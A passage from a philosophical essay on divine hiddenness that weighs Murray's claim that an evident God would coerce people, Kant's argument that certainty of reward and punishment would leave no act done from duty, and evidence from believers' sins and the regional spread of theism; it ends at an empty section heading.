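So doubt can free her from the pressure of prudence, but only if it is very deep. If she thinks a punishing God is as likely to exist as not, she still expects to lose nearly fifty times what she stands to gain. Many agnostics would put the chance that God exists well above 1%, although they might think a God who punishes people severely is less likely.

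Murray's penalty is also eternal, and so arguably infinite. Half a per cent of an infinite loss is infinite, and so is 90% of it. Unless she thinks the chance is exactly zero, her expected loss is infinite, however much she doubts. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, used this feature of infinite stakes to argue that people who are unsure whether God exists should wager that he does. If calculations like this decide what a person can reasonably choose, Murray's hidden God coerces nearly everyone, because the agnostic has as much reason to obey as the believer.

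Someone might avoid this result by discounting the future. Suppose the woman cares 5% less about a harm for each year she has to wait for it. Endless suffering that is a loss of 10 a year would then count as a total loss of 200 if it began next year, and of about 28 if it began forty years later. That is less than the 100 she gains by doing wrong, so she would be tempted even if she were certain of hell. But then the delay would leave her free to do wrong, and God would have no need to hide.

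Murray's argument must therefore be about how vivid a threat feels, not about what it would be rational to do. This is also the more plausible reading, since he talks about desires that compel people, and hardly anyone makes decisions by multiplying probabilities by infinite losses. Everyone knows that they will die, but most of the time they don't think about it. A phone call from a doctor can change that, even though death was already certain. On this reading, God's hiddenness preserves the choice to do wrong by keeping the threat of hell from feeling that vivid.

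If vividness is what coerces people, belief alone might leave them free to do wrong. Murray's claim is about people who are "powerfully aware" of God, but Schellenberg asks only that willing people believe that God exists. They could believe it in the way that most of us believe we will die, and God could decide how forcefully to remind them. Murray would need to show that nobody could believe firmly in a judging God without feeling coerced, but many ordinary believers seem not to feel coerced.

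It is also unclear why God would have to hide from everyone. If clear evidence would coerce many people but not all, God could give it privately to those it would not coerce, and give others as much as they could receive without being coerced. A defender could answer that people would tell others, and that if enough sensible people were certain of God, their neighbours would soon be certain too. But if those neighbours already resist the religious people they know, it is hard to see why a few more witnesses would make them certain.

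### An evident God who makes no threats

Murray's argument also assumes that people who were sure of God would be sure of the threat. God's existence and the threat are separate facts, as Adeimantus's clever young man saw. God could make it plain that there is a God and say nothing about hell.

Some of Olsen's examples apply here, although he aims them at other philosophers. He has never doubted that his father exists, yet he came to love his father and to value kindness and honesty for themselves. He also replies to Marilyn McCord Adams, who argued that God hides so that people can learn to trust God. Olsen imagines that God makes $100 appear in his pocket whenever he visits sick children in hospital. The money would soon harm his motives. But he could be certain that God exists and still visit the children for their own sake, as long as he didn't know what he would get for it.

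Olsen thinks Murray can avoid this reply because Christians believe that if God exists, so do heaven and hell, so anyone who knew that God existed would know about both. But Christians believe in hell because of what they think God has revealed, and nobody could infer it from God's existence alone. Swinburne connects God with punishment more convincingly, because people who were sure of a perfectly just God would expect some kind of reckoning, even if God never mentioned one.

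People who knew God well might expect a much gentler judgment than Murray does, though. Lovering notes that many people, religious or not, think eternal punishment is unjust whatever a person has done. If that is right, and a perfectly good God does nothing unjust, then people who knew God well would have good reason not to fear hell, so greater clarity about God would make the threat less frightening. Murray could insist that eternal punishment is just, but he would then be defending hiddenness with a doctrine that many people find harder to believe than God's existence.

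Another possible reply is that punishing people without warning is unfair, so a God who is going to judge us has to tell us. Alex Gillham defends something close to this in *Threats, Coercion, and Willingness to Damn*. He discusses the view that hell exists but nobody goes there, and argues that a perfect God might sometimes choose to threaten people. That may be right, but Murray is badly placed to use this reply. If fairness demands a clear warning, then a God who makes the threat ambiguous is also unfair. People who never hear of the judge are even less informed than people who know they will be judged but don't know the punishment.

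Even a God who never punished anyone might influence people through their wish for approval. Swinburne mentions the desire to please God alongside the fear of punishment, and Hick's argument depends on something similar. But a wish for approval rarely makes disobedience unreasonable. Children who adore their parents and know exactly what their parents want still often disobey them. The wish might affect why people do right, but on Murray's definition it wouldn't normally amount to coercion.

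### The people whom hiding harms

Lovering objects that God's hiding, which is supposed to let people develop a moral character, prevents some of them from doing so. He argues that people can't become good or bad through acts whose moral significance they know nothing about. He grants that an evident God would coerce others.

He illustrates this with soda machines. Terrorists have wired some machines to bombs in supermarkets, and philanthropists have wired others to dispensers that shower shoppers with cash. Brown buys a drink hoping to release the cash, but he unknowingly picks a machine wired to a bomb and kills scores of people. Lovering thinks that the purchase still reflects well on Brown's character, and that it would reflect badly on someone who hoped for the bomb and got the cash. On his view, what matters is what a person intends, so someone who doesn't think that anything is good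 or evil can't improve her character, because she never intends to do good.

Lovering thinks that hiddenness makes some people moral nihilists through no fault of their own, and that even their good deeds then do nothing to improve their characters. These people look honestly for evidence of God, find too little, and conclude that there is no God. They also believe, as many theists and atheists do, that without God nothing is right or wrong.

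From this he argues that God doesn't exist. If God exists, people can develop moral characters. But they can't if God is evident, because God then coerces them, or if God is hidden, because they are then blamelessly ignorant. God must be one or the other, so God doesn't exist.

Lovering's argument only works if "people" means the same thing throughout. But he explains that Murray's claim is about some people, and his own point about nihilists is also about some people. An evident God would harm one group and a hidden God another, which is a contradiction only if God has guaranteed the ability to everyone. Otherwise God has to compare the groups. Murray thinks an evident God would coerce most people, and blameless nihilists seem to be rare, since most nonbelievers have no doubt that cruelty is wrong. If those are the only harms, hiding may be the better choice.

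Spiegel argues that even the nihilists may be better off than Lovering supposes. God could have given everyone a conscience, a basic sense of right and wrong that doesn't depend on belief in God. Lovering considers the similar idea that God reveals moral truths through nature, and objects that nonbelievers wouldn't recognise them as coming from God. But they don't need to, since a woman can know that it's wrong to cheat an old man out of his savings without any view about who made it wrong.

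A convinced nihilist would say that her conscience is an illusion, but she may still deserve credit for being kind. If Arpaly is right about Huckleberry Finn, a nihilist who hands in a wallet because she feels sorry for its owner deserves praise too. Lovering's argument depends on the stricter view that people improve only when they mean to do what is morally good, and he mentions Kant in support.

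Murray could also say that the nihilist's loss is only partial, since she will sometimes take morality seriously, while a person under an evident God would never escape coercion. Lovering replies that such moments may be too few to make a practical difference. He adds that God's hiding has other bad effects, such as religious wars, moral confusion, and a feeling that one's life doesn't matter.

His more interesting reply is that obeying an evident God might not be the only reasonable option. According to scripture, God has commanded genocide and the stoning of adulterers, and a decent person might reasonably refuse such commands even if she went to hell for it. A slave whose master orders him to do only good things can still reasonably resist further coercion, even if he dies for it. And if God told Abraham to kill his son without meaning him to do it, other people could reasonably wonder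 whether God wants them to obey.

These cases show that a sufficiently terrible threat does not automatically make every alternative ineligible, as Murray's definition of coercion requires. But Murray is concerned with whether people could still lie, steal and cheat, not with commands that a decent person would refuse. The prospect of hell might make lying, stealing and cheating ineligible without making it unreasonable to refuse to stone an adulterer. Lovering's defence also weakens his own argument for atheism, which needs the premise that an evident God would coerce people. The more reasonable it is to defy such a God, the fewer people that God would coerce.

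## Kant: certainty of reward and punishment would leave no act done from duty

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that people who were certain of God would obey the moral law out of fear or hope and never out of duty, so none of their actions would have moral worth. His argument applies even if Murray is wrong and such people could still lie, steal and cheat.

The argument closes Kant's discussion of what he calls the highest good, a world in which people are perfectly virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. He thinks we have a duty to work towards this world and that it must therefore be possible. But nature doesn't distribute happiness according to virtue, and nobody becomes perfectly virtuous in one lifetime. He concludes that a moral person may have faith in an immortal soul, which has time to improve, and in a God who matches happiness to virtue. He had already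 argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that nobody can know that either exists. Kant grants that nature therefore seems to have treated us like a stepmother, giving us a task without the knowledge that would help us with it, but he argues that we are better off without that knowledge.

### The puppet show

Kant asks what would happen if we had this knowledge and human nature stayed as it is. Suppose a woman is selling a car with bad brakes to a buyer who hasn't noticed them. She starts with her inclinations, Kant's word for desires that come from her nature and not her reason. She wants the money. When she reflects, she wants whatever will satisfy her desires best and for longest, which Kant calls happiness. She considers the moral law last, and it limits what she may do to become happy. She ought to tell the buyer about the brakes but would rather not. She will sometimes give in to temptation,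 but Kant thinks people can gradually acquire moral strength through struggles like this one.

Now suppose she is certain of God and of eternal life. Kant says that both would stand constantly before her eyes with their "awful majesty". She wants lasting happiness, and nothing she could do with the money would be worth the punishment, so she tells the buyer. The command gets her to tell the truth but can't give her the right reason for telling it. Because she is always afraid, she never has to remind herself that honesty matters more than money. Kant concludes that most people would do right from fear, a few from hope and nobody from duty. He compares human life under these conditions to a puppet show, in which the figures make the right gestures but have no life in them.

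Kant expects a proof of God's existence to have the same effect as a vision, because he says that whatever we can prove perfectly is as certain to us as what we see. This seems too quick, since certainty would keep the woman afraid only if it also kept God on her mind. For the same reason, firm belief in hell need not coerce anybody in Murray's sense.

### Why it would not matter if people still sinned

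Kant says that people with this knowledge would avoid breaking the moral law, and philosophers often group him with Swinburne for that reason. Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, reports that the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann takes this claim literally. On Timmermann's reading, Kant believed that our concern for our happiness as a whole would outweigh any particular desire. Shaul thinks this is open to doubt, for the same reasons that count against Swinburne's version.

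Paytas points out that Kant's main argument doesn't need the claim that people certain of God would never do wrong. A woman who is certain of God might still be so short of money that she sells her car without mentioning its faulty brakes. That night she thinks of hell, and the next morning she calls the buyer and confesses. She was free to do wrong, since she did it, but her confession has no moral worth if she made it only from fear. If everyone's good deeds were done only from fear, none would have moral worth, however much wrongdoing there was.

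Schellenberg can answer Swinburne by pointing out that devout people still sin, but this doesn't answer Kant, whose claim is about why they act rightly when they do. Shaul notes that leaving out the claim about wrongdoing departs slightly from what Kant wrote, and suggests that the gain in plausibility may be worth it.

### Watkins: duty when interest points the same way

Eric Watkins, another Kant scholar, took up the passage because of the modern debate about hiddenness. Watkins (2009), in *Kant on the Hiddenness of God*, asks whether Kant can explain why God doesn't make his existence overwhelmingly obvious. Shaul quotes his reconstruction of the argument, which has four premises. Slightly reworded, it goes as follows:

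1. If we knew everything, we would know that God exists and will reward our good actions and punish our bad ones for ever.
2. If we knew that, we would have to act out of hope or fear, and could not act out of respect for the moral law.
3. In that case none of our actions could have moral worth.
4. At least some of our actions could have moral worth.
5. So we don't know everything and, in particular, we don't know that God exists and will reward and punish us.

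Watkins rejects the second premise. He says we might still come to respect the moral law even if fear gave us reason enough to behave well. Children behave well at first because of rewards and punishments, and become able to act from duty as they grow up. Kant describes moral education in much the same way. He allows that a teacher may have to appeal to an uncultivated mind's own advantage or alarm it with the prospect of loss, and he compares these inducements to leading-strings, the straps parents once used to hold up toddlers learning to walk.

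Watkins adds that, on Kant's own view, we can always act from duty, whatever we want. If the woman ought to tell the truth because it is right, she can, even if she fears hell. A defender of Kant might retreat to a weaker claim, since Kant wrote that nobody *would* act from duty, while Watkins's second premise is that nobody *could*. But it would be very odd if billions of people could all act from duty and none of them ever did. Schellenberg makes the same objection to Swinburne without relying on Kant's theory of freedom, arguing that people could still learn to do right for the right reason if God's existence were evident.

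People who knew about God's justice would presumably also know that God rewards virtue and not just correct behaviour, so obeying out of fear would earn them nothing. According to Shaul, Timmermann considers whether this would lead them to act from duty after all. Shaul answers that anyone who turned to duty for the sake of the reward would still be acting for the reward. They would be like a young man who will inherit a fortune only if he marries for love. He can't marry for love in order to collect the money, but he might start courting someone for the money and then fall in love with her. Likewise, the hope of heaven might get people to practise honesty until they cared about it for its own sake.

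Kant also claims in the *Groundwork* that the pure thought of duty influences people far more powerfully than all other incentives, a passage Tomasi quotes in *God, the Highest Good, and the Rationality of Faith*. It's hard to see why such a powerful motive would never prevail over fear.

Kant argues that selfish motives weaken the moral law's influence on us. He imagines telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people want to join in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn. The man turns down gifts and high rank. His friends abandon him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and a prince threatens his liberty and his life. Finally his family, facing destitution, beg him to give in, and he still refuses. The boy's approval turns to admiration, then to amazement and veneration. Kant infers that since virtue moves us more when every advantage is gone, any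 thought of our own happiness must hinder the moral law's influence.

The story doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The boy is a spectator, and the man's losses impress him partly because they make the man's motive easier to see by ruling out selfish explanations, as Glaucon's test was meant to do. Whether hope of a reward would have weakened that motive is a question for psychology.

### The gallows

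Paytas and Timmermann have a better defence of Kant. They agree that a person can act from duty even when duty happens to coincide with her interest. But they think she could never have learned to do so if the two had always seemed to coincide.

Paytas and Timmermann both rely on what Kant calls respect, the feeling that the moral law produces in us when it checks our desires. Paytas's *God's Awful Majesty Before Our Eyes* (2017) argues that people who knew God would no longer experience conflict between self-interest and the moral law, and so could not develop virtue. Timmermann's *Why Some Things Must Remain Unknown* (2015) similarly holds that knowledge of a just God would end the friction between the moral law and our inclinations, and undermine respect for the law.

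Kant illustrates this kind of experience with a story about a gallows, which Paytas retells. A man says he can't control his lust. Kant asks him to suppose that somebody puts up a gallows in front of the house where he goes to satisfy it, and will hang him as soon as he has done so. The man realises at once that he could control himself, because he wants to live more than he wants the pleasure. Kant then asks what he would do if a prince threatened him with the same gallows unless he helped to ruin an innocent man by lying about him. He may not know whether he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could refuse.

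The man learns from the question about lust only that he can give up one desire for a stronger one, as animals can. In the question about the lie, his strongest desire is to obey the prince and live, yet he recognises that he could refuse. He knows that he can because he knows that he ought to. Paytas thinks that this is how people discover that they are free to put the moral law above their own happiness, though most do so in less dreadful circumstances, and that they can't respect the law properly until they have discovered it.

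If the man were certain of God, he would lose the rest of his earthly life by refusing the prince and might lose an eternity by lying. The choice about the lie would then be like the choice about lust, since he would only be giving up something he wanted for something he wanted more. He would still be afraid of dying, but Paytas argues that sacrificing happiness now for happiness later isn't enough to show people this freedom. Like people who go to the dentist, they would learn little about their moral powers, because as far as they could tell they would just be prudent animals.

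This defence treats every pull against duty as a wish for one's own happiness. Kant's example of the honest man pressed to slander Anne Boleyn makes that hard to believe, because his family would suffer if he refused. If he were certain of heaven, he would know that refusing was best for him, but he might still be desperate to spare his children from poverty. His love for them would then pull against both his duty and his own interest. Kant would count this love as one more inclination and expect the man's concern for eternal happiness to outweigh it, but a reader who thinks that parents care about their children for the children's sake need not agree.

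People can also be certain that a judge exists and still be mistaken about what the judge wants. Huckleberry Finn expects to go to hell for helping Jim, and he helps him anyway. If Arpaly reads him correctly, his belief in punishment gave him an experience very like that of the man threatened by the prince. An evident God could prevent such mistakes only by making the moral law as plain as his own existence.

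### What Kant was trying to prove

Watkins and Paytas both connect the passage to the question of why God hides, but Shaul argues that both mistake Kant's conclusion. Watkins takes Kant to conclude that we don't know God. Paytas takes him to conclude that hiding is consistent with God's perfect rationality, because a rational God wouldn't make human life meaningless by removing the possibility of virtue. On Shaul's reading, Kant takes it as already proved that we can't know God or immortality, and asks whether this is a handicap. He concludes that our powers of knowledge are "wisely adapted" to our moral purpose, which means only that they don't make the highest good impossible. Any explanation the passage gives of why God hides is a by-product.

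Shaul sets out the whole argument in thirteen premises. The first six are the ones that lead from knowledge of God to the disappearance of duty:

1. If we knew that God and the immortal soul existed, we would know that God will reward our virtue and punish our vice.
2. If we knew that, hope and fear would always be enough to make us do what the moral law requires.
3. If they were always enough, we would never experience a conflict between our inclinations and our duty.
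4. If we never experienced that conflict, we would never need to develop our reason in order to resist our inclinations.
5. If we never needed to develop our reason, we never would.
6. If we never did, we would act only from inclination and never from duty.

Kant then reasons that if nobody acted from duty, nobody's actions or character would have moral worth, and nobody could come to deserve happiness.

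Shaul thinks the first, second, fifth and sixth premises are the most vulnerable. Against the first, Watkins suggests that a person might know that there is some ultimate ground of everything possible without knowing that it judges human beings. Shaul thinks Kant can reply that this would not count as knowing God. Kant can also say that the philosophers he opposes, who claim to know God by reason alone, also claim to know God's moral character.

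The gallows matter to the fifth premise, and Shaul asks why it wouldn't be enough to imagine them. The man in Kant's example never faces the prince, since Kant only asks him what he would do, and the boy who hears about Anne Boleyn risks nothing. People certain of God would have to set their certainty aside to imagine such a case, but that shouldn't be difficult, since Glaucon's listeners could presumably imagine the ring without believing in it. Paytas and Timmermann might say that these stories would mean nothing to people who had never felt a conflict of their own. Shaul considers that answer uncertain at best, because Kant often writes as if thinking of the moral law were enough to awaken respect for it.

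The sixth premise conflicts with Kant's view that even a hardened criminal can act from duty at any moment. In a later book on religion, Kant describes gradual moral improvement as the visible form of a change of character that happens all at once, outside the world we experience. Shaul points out that such a change could hardly depend on a particular earlier experience. But Kant also insists that people must struggle and improve over time, and if that struggle is essential, the premise stands. Kant's view of people who have nothing left to struggle against is also unclear. His ideal is a person who does her duty gladly, so he can't think that harmony between duty and desire is bad in itself, but he also says that someone who reached this ideal would have gone beyond virtue.

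Shaul leaves open whether the argument is sound because these questions about Kant's moral psychology are still unsettled. He also asks only whether Kant's premises are true by Kant's own standards, so even a favourable answer wouldn't show that anyone else should accept them.

### Whether an early conflict would be enough

Paytas says people need to be ignorant of God only for their first experience of conflict. One of his reasons is that Kant thought moral progress continues after death, when people would presumably know God. If knowing God made progress impossible, nobody could improve in the afterlife.

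This makes it harder to explain why God would hide from people for their whole lives. Most of us felt duty conflict with self-interest in childhood, for instance when a brother or sister was being blamed for something we had broken. God could wait until each child had been through something like that. Paytas replies that virtue takes continual struggle, and that for some people, at some stages, knowledge of God might remove obstacles they still need. Shaul suggests instead that God couldn't or wouldn't change our powers of knowledge partway through our lives.

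Neither answer does much to explain why God would stay hidden from the people Schellenberg has in mind. If only some people at some stages need the struggle, God could show himself to the rest, including a woman of eighty who has been looking for God since she was a girl. If the dead can go on improving while they know God, it is unclear why she couldn't do the same in this life. She wouldn't need new powers of knowledge either, because Schellenberg asks only that willing people have enough evidence to believe, and other people seem to have had enough with the powers they have.

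The actual world may not be uncertain enough for this argument either. Paytas says that to have the gallows experience, people must lack any grounds for believing that obeying the moral law serves their interest. But millions of children have grown up in places where everyone took heaven and hell for granted, and if he is right, many of them should have become puppets. He could reply that they had only faith rather than knowledge, but a child who has heard about hell from everyone she trusts is unlikely to feel the difference.

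### Real sacrifice

Cullison's objection to Schellenberg, about people who die for others believing that death is the end, also bears on Kant's argument. If people were certain of an afterlife under a just God, nobody could knowingly give up her whole future for another person. Paytas similarly claims that nobody who knew God could see obedience to the moral law as a genuine sacrifice of happiness. But Paytas is explaining how people become able to act from duty, while Cullison's point would hold even for people who already acted perfectly from duty, because they would have less to give up. A reader could therefore accept Cullison's point without accepting anything Kant says about respect. Kant would probably have some sympathy with it, since he says that the virtue of the man who won't slander Anne Boleyn is worth so much only because he gives up so much for it.

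Cullison's point depends on people being certain of an afterlife, but God could be evident without that certainty. Kant's result requires knowledge of both God and immortality, because virtue often goes unrewarded in this life. People who were sure of God but unsure of an afterlife might suspect that a just God would compensate them, but someone who dies with only that suspicion is still risking everything.

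Also, hardly anyone dies for somebody else, so God would be keeping hundreds of millions of people ignorant to let a few of them die more nobly. A father who sits up all night with a sick child usually doesn't expect anything in return, and we don't admire him less if the child looks after him in his old age. So the point doesn't extend easily to everyday sacrifices, even though a just God would presumably reward those too.

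### Which premises a non-Kantian has to accept

Kant's conclusion that *none* of our actions would have moral worth depends on his view that only actions done from duty have it. Paytas concedes that people who knew God might still do right out of sympathy, but says sympathy isn't enough for moral worth. Arpaly and others who think it is enough will reject Kant's conclusion. On their view, the woman deserves credit if she mentions the brakes because she is worried about the buyer's children, and a proof of God's existence wouldn't stop her from worrying about them.

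A reader who agrees with Kant about duty has several more things to accept:

- People who were certain of God would also be certain that God would repay them.
- This certainty would be on their minds whenever they had a moral choice to make.
- Respect for the moral law begins only with a felt conflict between duty and interest.
- People need such conflicts all their lives, or at least for much longer than childhood.

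The claim about how respect begins is the least secure, because it concerns how people develop, and Kant and his defenders support it with imagined cases rather than observations of children. The claim about lifelong conflict is also weak, since Paytas partly gives it up to allow for progress after death.

Paytas thinks a defender of hiddenness has only to make such premises reasonably plausible, not to prove them. That is a fair standard, but small doubts about each premise add up. If a reader gave each of these four claims, and Kant's view of duty, an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. Even a 17% chance ought to bother Schellenberg a little, because he thinks it is a necessary truth that a loving God would be open to everyone. But it is too low for anyone else to feel sure that this is why God hides.

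A more modest claim, which doesn't need most of these premises, is that a very large reward or punishment might make people less likely to act for better reasons, even though they still could. A non-Kantian can take that possibility seriously, but the claim would need evidence from real people.

Kant defends our lack of *knowledge*, whereas Schellenberg complains about people who lack *belief*. Kant wants people to believe in a just God. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he had written that without God and a future life, people would admire moral ideas but not be moved to act on them. Some scholars think he still treated the prospect of reward as a necessary motive then, though Geismann, in *On the Alleged Pre-Critical Moral Philosophy in Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, rejects this reading. By 1788 Kant thought faith was harmless because it grows out of a moral disposition, with people respecting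 the moral law first and coming to believe in the judge afterwards.

Kant adds that this faith may waver even in good people but can never turn into unbelief. If that were true, no morally serious person who looked honestly for God would end up an atheist. Schellenberg thinks many do, and Kant's argument about certainty doesn't explain why God would leave them without even faith, which Kant thought was compatible with acting from duty.

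## Whether people certain of punishment could still do wrong

Evidence that people who are certain of God often do wrong would undermine Murray's and Swinburne's arguments, but not Kant's. Schellenberg thinks we already have such evidence, because many people have no doubt that God exists, and they lie, cheat and break promises like everyone else.

### Paul and the nursery door

Schellenberg's best-known example is the apostle Paul. According to the Acts of the Apostles, Paul was travelling to Damascus to arrest Christians when a light from heaven blinded him and Jesus spoke to him. He kept preaching despite beatings and prison, so he presumably had little doubt about God. Yet in chapter 7 of his letter to the Romans he complains that he keeps doing the evil he doesn't want to do.

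In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne gives the example of a boy who would like to hit his brother but knows that his mother is looking in at the door. If the boy wants her approval more than he wants to hit his brother, he will behave. Swinburne thinks that the boy then has no free choice between good and evil, because people have that choice only when they believe that one act is better but, on balance, want to do the other. When people most want to do what they believe is better, he argues, they inevitably do what is good.

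This argument assumes less than Murray's, because the mother doesn't have to threaten anything. Swinburne's God is also less frightening than Murray's, since Swinburne doesn't think God would impose endless, intense suffering on wrongdoers who would rather not exist. He thinks people who persistently do wrong gradually lose their sensitivity to the good. Anyone who believes in God and reflects on this will realise that doing wrong risks her eternal well-being, which gives her a second reason to behave.

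Doubt weakens both reasons. If the boy isn't sure his mother is there, he may think he can get away with hitting his brother. He could also be free without any doubt, if he hated his brother enough to hit him in front of her or didn't care what she thought. Swinburne suggests that Satan was perhaps like this when God first made him, fully aware of God but too proud to mind God's disapproval. God could leave us free in the same way by making us nastier, but Swinburne thinks it is better for us to have natural affection for other people and a strong wish for God's love. He concludes that not even God can give us those good desires, a strong awareness of God, and a free choice between good and evil at once.

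A cruel man who cares nothing for God's opinion could see God plainly and remain free to sin, so, oddly, God would have less reason to hide from cruel people than from kind ones. Paul, who had a vision of Christ on his way to arrest people for their religion, might fit this, but it would be hard to argue that cruel people generally have better evidence of God than kind ones.

### Small sins and large ones

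Swinburne explains that Paul could commit venial sins but not mortal ones. In Catholic teaching, a mortal sin is a grave wrong, committed knowingly and deliberately, that cuts a person off from God. A venial sin is a lesser wrong that damages the relationship without ending it. Swinburne thinks that someone with a moderately strong belief in God can still do wrong when the choice is quick and instinctive and the act isn't obviously bad, such as snapping at a friend or exaggerating a story. Such a person couldn't think the matter over and then reject everything that God stands for. Swinburne wants people to have that larger choice, and he says that someone who has it through no fault of his own has an advantage over Paul.

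Schellenberg replies that granting this gives up most of the argument, and Paytas agrees. If people who are aware of God can still do wrong, it isn't obvious that they have lost morally significant freedom. Plantinga defines that freedom as the ability to choose between good and evil, and doesn't require the evil to be enormous. A man who can be patient or petty with his wife every day for forty years has plenty of opportunity to become better or worse.

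Swinburne can fall back on the claim that an evident God would remove only the gravest choices. That would be a smaller loss, and it would be harder to justify God's hiding from willing people to prevent it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his warning that persistent venial sin can make mortal sin possible. He also quotes Paul's worry that, after preaching to others, he might be rejected himself. If the warning is right, Paul did have the gravest choices, because he could reach them through enough small ones. I suspect most people who do dreadful things come to them gradually in this way.

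Firm believers also seem to commit grave sins. In the Bible, King David sleeps with another man's wife. When she becomes pregnant, he sends a letter ordering his commander to put her husband where the fighting is fiercest, so that he will die. David believed in God and still planned this killing. The Catholic Church requires its members to confess their mortal sins, so it assumes that believers can commit them.

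Swinburne could say that David must have forgotten God that week. He quotes an early monk, St Isaiah the Solitary, who told people to remember that God sees all their thoughts, "and then you will never sin". This advice assumes that believers forget, since nobody needs reminding of something constantly in front of him. But if every serious sin counts as proof that the sinner had forgotten God, no believer's sin could be evidence against Swinburne's view. He would need an independent way to tell how aware of God a person was.

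### Whether certainty is different from faith

A defender of Murray might say that Paul and David had only faith, and that knowledge would have stopped them. Paytas accepts that faith and knowledge could differ in this way, but he still thinks the sins of people who are extremely confident that God exists are substantial evidence that people who knew it could sin too. This is reasonable if behaviour changes gradually with confidence. In that case, if people go on sinning as they move from 50% to 99% sure, the last 1% shouldn't make much difference.

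There is some evidence that the last step to certainty matters more than its size suggests. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200 pounds), but 92% of them chose it. People seem to find a sure loss much harder to accept than a very likely one, perhaps because a sure loss leaves them nothing to hope for. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that nobody is watching might cling to it in the same way, and might behave very differently without it. The choices were hypothetical, though, and losing money is very different from going to hell.

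Many believers also say they have no doubts. Maitzen (2006), in *Divine hiddenness and the demographics of theism*, asks what has happened to the freedom of people who are as certain of God's existence as of anything else they believe. He mentions a survey in which 88% of Americans reportedly said they had never doubted it, though he notes that the philosopher who reported the figure gave no source. People may exaggerate their certainty to a pollster, but even if only one in a hundred of those who claim this described themselves correctly, Murray would still have to explain millions of Americans.

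A better reason for thinking that Paul's case doesn't test Murray's claim is that Paul expected forgiveness. In the chapter before his confession, he asks whether people should go on sinning so that God can show them more grace, and tells his readers that they shouldn't. Someone who thinks that repentance will cancel the penalty can be certain of God without being certain of punishment, just as a motorist can see a traffic officer and know that the officer will probably let him off if he apologises.

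So Paul's case is weak evidence of how people would behave if they were certain of punishment. It is better evidence about people who are certain of God, which is the case Schellenberg cares about. If Paul could know God, expect mercy and remain free to do wrong, a loving God could make the same possible for other people. Murray can reply that Paul still feared rejection, and that traditional Christianity promises mercy only to those who repent. But a threat that people can escape by sincerely repenting leaves them much more room to choose than the mugger's threat does.

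### Thailand and Saudi Arabia

Maitzen thinks the strongest evidence against explanations like Murray's is where nonbelievers live. According to the 2004 figures he uses, at least 95% of people in Saudi Arabia were Muslims and therefore believed in God. In Thailand, 95% were Buddhists, so he infers that at most 5% believed in the God of monotheism. By these figures, nonbelief was about twenty times as common in Thailand.

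If God hides from the people whom clear knowledge would coerce, such people should also be about twenty times as common in Thailand as in Saudi Arabia. Maitzen finds this incredible. Some individuals are more susceptible than others to fear of punishment, but he expects these differences to even out over millions of people, just as some people are deaf but no country is almost entirely deaf. Culture and politics, by contrast, easily explain why Thais grow up Buddhist and Saudis grow up Muslim.

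Maitzen's argument also avoids a difficulty for Schellenberg, who has to persuade us that particular nonbelievers aren't resisting God. Daniel Howard-Snyder and Paul Moser had pointed out that it is hard to know whether any given nonbeliever has the motives that would give God a reason to hide. Maitzen only has to assume that these motives aren't twenty times as common on one side of Asia as on the other.

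Jason Marsh replied to him in 2008, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the reply. Marsh relies on Molinism, the view that God knows what every person would freely do in any situation. Some people might reject God during their earthly lives if they believed in him, whatever he did, but come to love him if they saw him after death. God would know who they are and would have them born in places where they are unlikely to believe, which would keep them innocent until they are ready. If there are enough such people, whole countries of nonbelievers are no more surprising if God exists than if he doesn't.

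This reply may work against Maitzen, but it doesn't help Murray. Marsh's nonbelievers would reject God if they believed, so they would still be free to do about the worst thing a believer can do. Murray fears that people who were powerfully aware of God could not do such things. To use Marsh's idea, he would have to say that God places people who are easily deterred by fear in mostly nontheistic countries such as Thailand, and people who are harder to deter in mostly theistic ones such as Saudi Arabia.

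The encyclopedia also notes that such replies seem rather offensive, because they suppose that nonbelieving populations consist of people who would respond badly to God. Marsh could answer that the fault lies in individuals whom God has gathered together, not in their nationality or ancestry. But he would still be attributing that fault to nearly everyone in Thailand, and his only evidence would be that his theory requires it.

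The history of Arabia makes the reply even harder to believe. Until the seventh century, most people there worshipped many gods, and a few generations later most were Muslims. On Marsh's theory, God must have started sending a different kind of soul to Arabia at about the time Muhammad's followers took control of it. No observation could refute this, but it would be a strange coincidence.

Murray would do better to deny that God hides from Thais in particular. God might leave the evidence equally ambiguous everywhere, and people might then believe whatever those around them believe. Max Baker-Hytch, another critic of Maitzen, argues that religious beliefs would cluster by region whether or not God exists, because we rely on other people for most of what we know and tend to trust those who resemble us or have prestige. T. J. Mawson suggests that God wants everyone to believe, but cares more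 about not interfering with people's freedom to spread or suppress belief.

Swinburne expects some clustering of belief and nonbelief. He thinks that helping one another to find God is a great good, and that people can do it only if many start out ignorant of him. Because each generation learns mainly from the one before, he concludes that whole cultures must be ignorant of God. Maitzen's objection to valuing religious diversity also applies here. If it is useful for believers and nonbelievers to live in the same world, it would surely be more useful for them to live near each other.

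The geography of belief is a problem for the idea that ambiguity protects moral choice, though it doesn't show that God would not leave the world ambiguous. Nearly every Saudi child learns that God sees everything and will judge everyone on the last day. If this belief coerces people, God has allowed about 25 million Saudis to lose their moral freedom. If it doesn't, God could give Thais the same belief without taking away their moral freedom. Murray would have to say that belief learned from parents and teachers is much less powerful than the awareness he has in mind. That may be true, but Schellenberg would be content if willing nonbelievers had a belief as strong as the average Saudi's.

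God's absence has not spared Thais the fear of punishment after death either. Buddhist tradition describes hells where people suffer for their bad deeds before being reborn, though no judge sends them there, and some Thai temples have gardens of painted statues that show the tortures in detail. Prehistoric people may have had similar fears. The encyclopedia also describes a later argument in which Marsh says that many early humans had no concept of God and believed instead in limited and sometimes mean spirits. If God hid from them so that they wouldn't behave well out of fear of unseen powers, hiding did not work very well.

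### Belief in hell and national crime rates

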